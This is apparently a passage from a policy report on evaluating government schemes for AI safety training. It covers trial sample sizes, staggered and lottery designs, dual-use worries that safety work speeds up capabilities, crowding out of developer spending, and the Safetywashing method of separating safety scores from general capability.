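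The AI Safety Index depends more on expert judgement. Seven reviewers grade nine companies using 37 indicators, and each reviewer decides how to weight them. In July 2026, Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and Mistral got the lowest score. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer since the previous edition, so the fall may not reflect a change in OpenAI's conduct. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure.

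A government that funds a firm could avoid some of these problems by requiring the firm to share its testing records privately. It would have to do this for small firms anyway, because neither study covers a firm like the one with the hospital letters.

### How many firms does a trial need?

Suppose a government wants to know whether expert advice leads firms to test every release on examples with known answers. About 20% of firms already do this, and officials hope to raise the share to 30%. They draw lots to decide which firms get the offer. They accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of firms needed in each group is

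n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share without the offer and p₂ the share with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With shares of 0.2 and 0.3, this is 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 firms in each group.

That assumes every firm takes up the offer. In the UK's AI training fund, only 55% of approved firms claimed their grant. If 55% of firms use the advice, the share of the whole group that tests every release rises by 5.5 points, to 25.5%, and the trial needs about 910 firms in each group. Evaluators can't simply leave out the firms that ignored the offer, because those that used it were probably keener to begin with.

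Scoring mistakes also make the effect harder to see. The first-round disagreements in Wang and colleagues' study would arise if each scorer independently got about 14% of the answers wrong, with errors equally likely in either direction. At that error rate, true shares of 20% and 30% would be measured as 29% and 36%.

| Situation | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Share rises from 20% to 30%, all firms use the advice | 290 |
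| Same, but 14% of scores are wrong | 660 |
| Same, but only 55% of firms use the advice | 910 |
| Both problems at once | 2,140 |
| Share rises from 20% to 50%, all firms use the advice | 36 |

A trial with two groups of 910 needs 1,820 firms, more than three times the number that applied to the UK fund before officials abandoned its trial. T-Up took on only about 20 firms a year. But a small trial can test intensive help if the help works very well, as the last row shows.

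### Learning more from a few firms

A government can learn more from a small number of firms by staggering their entry. If it has places for 40 firms, it could draw lots to decide which ten start now and which start in six, 12 or 18 months. Every firm eventually gets help, so fewer complain. Evaluators test all 40 every six months and compare the firms that have started with those still waiting. They compare them on the same date because AI tools improve so quickly that all the firms might do better by the end, even without help. The main risk is that waiting firms postpone training they would otherwise have paid for, as seems to have happened in England's Employer Training Pilots. Evaluators also lose their comparison group once the last ten firms have started.

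If officials must choose the best applicants, they can compare firms just above and below the funding cut-off, as in the study of American energy grants. But a scheme with 16 winners a round would need many rounds to provide enough firms to compare. Since nobody can reliably rank the middle of the list, it may be better to choose among those applicants by lottery. With 40 applicants and 20 places, officials could fund the ten best, reject the ten worst and draw lots among the other 20 for the remaining places.

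Whatever the design, counting the faults each engineer finds gives much more information than recording a yes or no for each firm. Suppose engineers waiting for a course find eight of 20 planted faults on average and trained engineers find 11, with a standard deviation of three in each group. About 17 engineers in each group would then be enough to give an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

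The people who mark the test must not know who took the course. The teachers shouldn't know the planted faults either, or they may teach the answers. Each engineer should also get a tool with no planted faults, because otherwise someone who reports everything as a fault would get full marks. The same test would work for the staff of assurance firms and government institutes. Evaluators would still need to check some months later whether the engineers use their skill at work, perhaps by reporting a flaw without warning.

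### Could safety training speed up AI itself?

A scheme might pass all these tests and still do harm, because the skills it teaches can be dual-use, serving other purposes as well as safety. An engineer who learns why a model leaves drugs out of letters also learns how to build a better model. Alignment research makes a product more useful as well as safer, and Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn governments in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that some of it may advance capabilities more than safeguards.

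*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic do more harm than good on average, because their methods help the company turn models into products and their research on a dangerous ability may inspire others to build it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises the worry that some alignment techniques make AI more useful to malicious people. It suggests that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of this risk.

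Guest and colleagues also describe a less obvious danger, the "dangerous valley", in which a safety improvement increases harm by making it profitable to launch a product that is still dangerous. Suppose a firm could earn £60,000 by launching a medical tool that would do £400,000 of harm, of which the firm would bear a fifth. The firm would lose £20,000, so it doesn't launch. Better testing then halves the harm to £200,000. The firm's share falls to £40,000, so it launches the tool and makes £20,000, while patients and clinics suffer £160,000 of harm that they would have avoided without the improvement. Further improvement would get the firm out of the valley, as would a regulator with the power to block the launch.

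Supporters reply that firms will build models anyway, and every firm that builds them needs people who can make them safe. The letters firm, for example, will sell its tool whether or not its engineer knows how to test it. Training may also increase safety work by a larger proportion than capability work. If 1,000 people work on making models more capable and 100 work on safety, a programme that sends ten people to each increases capability work by 1% and safety work by 10%. This persuades people who care mainly about the balance between the two, but not someone who thinks the world needs more time, because the ten extra capability researchers still speed up AI development.

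In the MATS survey, one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, and two more did so too late to be counted. This is only partly reassuring about where trainees go, because safety researchers at the big laboratories generally counted themselves as working on alignment, and they are the people the strongest critics worry about.

Guest and colleagues still think governments should fund alignment work, because they expect governments can manage these problems. They would favour projects that reduce risk a lot relative to any improvement in the product. They also suggest sharing some findings only with groups that work to reduce risk, perhaps through national safety institutes.

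### Would rich developers have paid anyway?

Guest and colleagues point out that public money for alignment might just pay for work developers would have done anyway, since companies already have good reasons to make their models useful. The sums involved make this plausible. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its foundation would invest at least $1 billion in the 12 months from March 2026, with protecting society from AI's risks as a core focus, as the first part of a $25 billion commitment that also covers health. Britain's AISI has £66 million a year. A government grant for safety research at OpenAI would probably go mostly to work the company would otherwise have funded itself.

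Free testing could have the same effect if a laboratory employs fewer testers of its own because it expects AISI to attack its safeguards. It could also have the opposite effect, because a company may test harder when it knows that outsiders will look for what it missed. Crowding out is hardly a concern for the firm with the hospital letters, which spends almost nothing on testing that public money could replace.

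A government could ask each developer how much it spends on safety staff, computing and outside testers before and after public support begins. There are too few frontier laboratories for a statistical test, but a large fall in one company's own spending would be easy to see. Officials could also make support conditional on the company maintaining that spending, provided they define safety work tightly enough to stop the company from relabelling other projects as safety work.

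### Evidence that could settle the dispute

To settle the dispute over dual use, evaluators need to separate gains in safety from gains in general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) offer a method in *Safetywashing*. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score per model. The score was the weighted sum of test results that best captured the differences between the models, accounting for about 71% of the variation. The researchers then checked whether the more capable models also did better on safety tests.

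Ren and colleagues found that models with greater general capability often scored higher on safety tests too. The correlation with capability was 79% for MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers match people's preferences and is commonly used to assess alignment. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. A firm could therefore raise such a "safety" score just by switching to a bigger model. The models studied are now old, so evaluators would have to repeat the exercise with current ones. Ren and colleagues also note that a test can have a low correlation with capability and still be a poor measure of safety.

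A government could choose by lot which firms to train. It could then compare the models of trained and untrained firms on tests of general ability and on safety tests whose scores don't simply rise with general ability.

| What evaluators compare | Result that supports the critics | Result that supports the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Models of trained and untrained firms | Ability improves as much as safety | Safety improves and ability barely changes |
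| Trainees' daily work two years later | Mostly making models more capable | Mostly finding and fixing harm |
| A developer's own safety spending | Falls when public support arrives | Stays the same or rises |

Evaluators should ask trainees what work they do, because an employer's name or a job title doesn't show whether that work makes models safer or more capable. Evaluators should also avoid rewarding schemes only for what is easy to count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. A scheme that pays for measurable progress could shift towards capability work for the same reason.

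Even a perfect trial comparing trained and untrained firms would miss one of the critics' main concerns. If a trained engineer publishes a method that makes every model more capable, untrained firms can use it too, so the trial will show no difference between the two groups.
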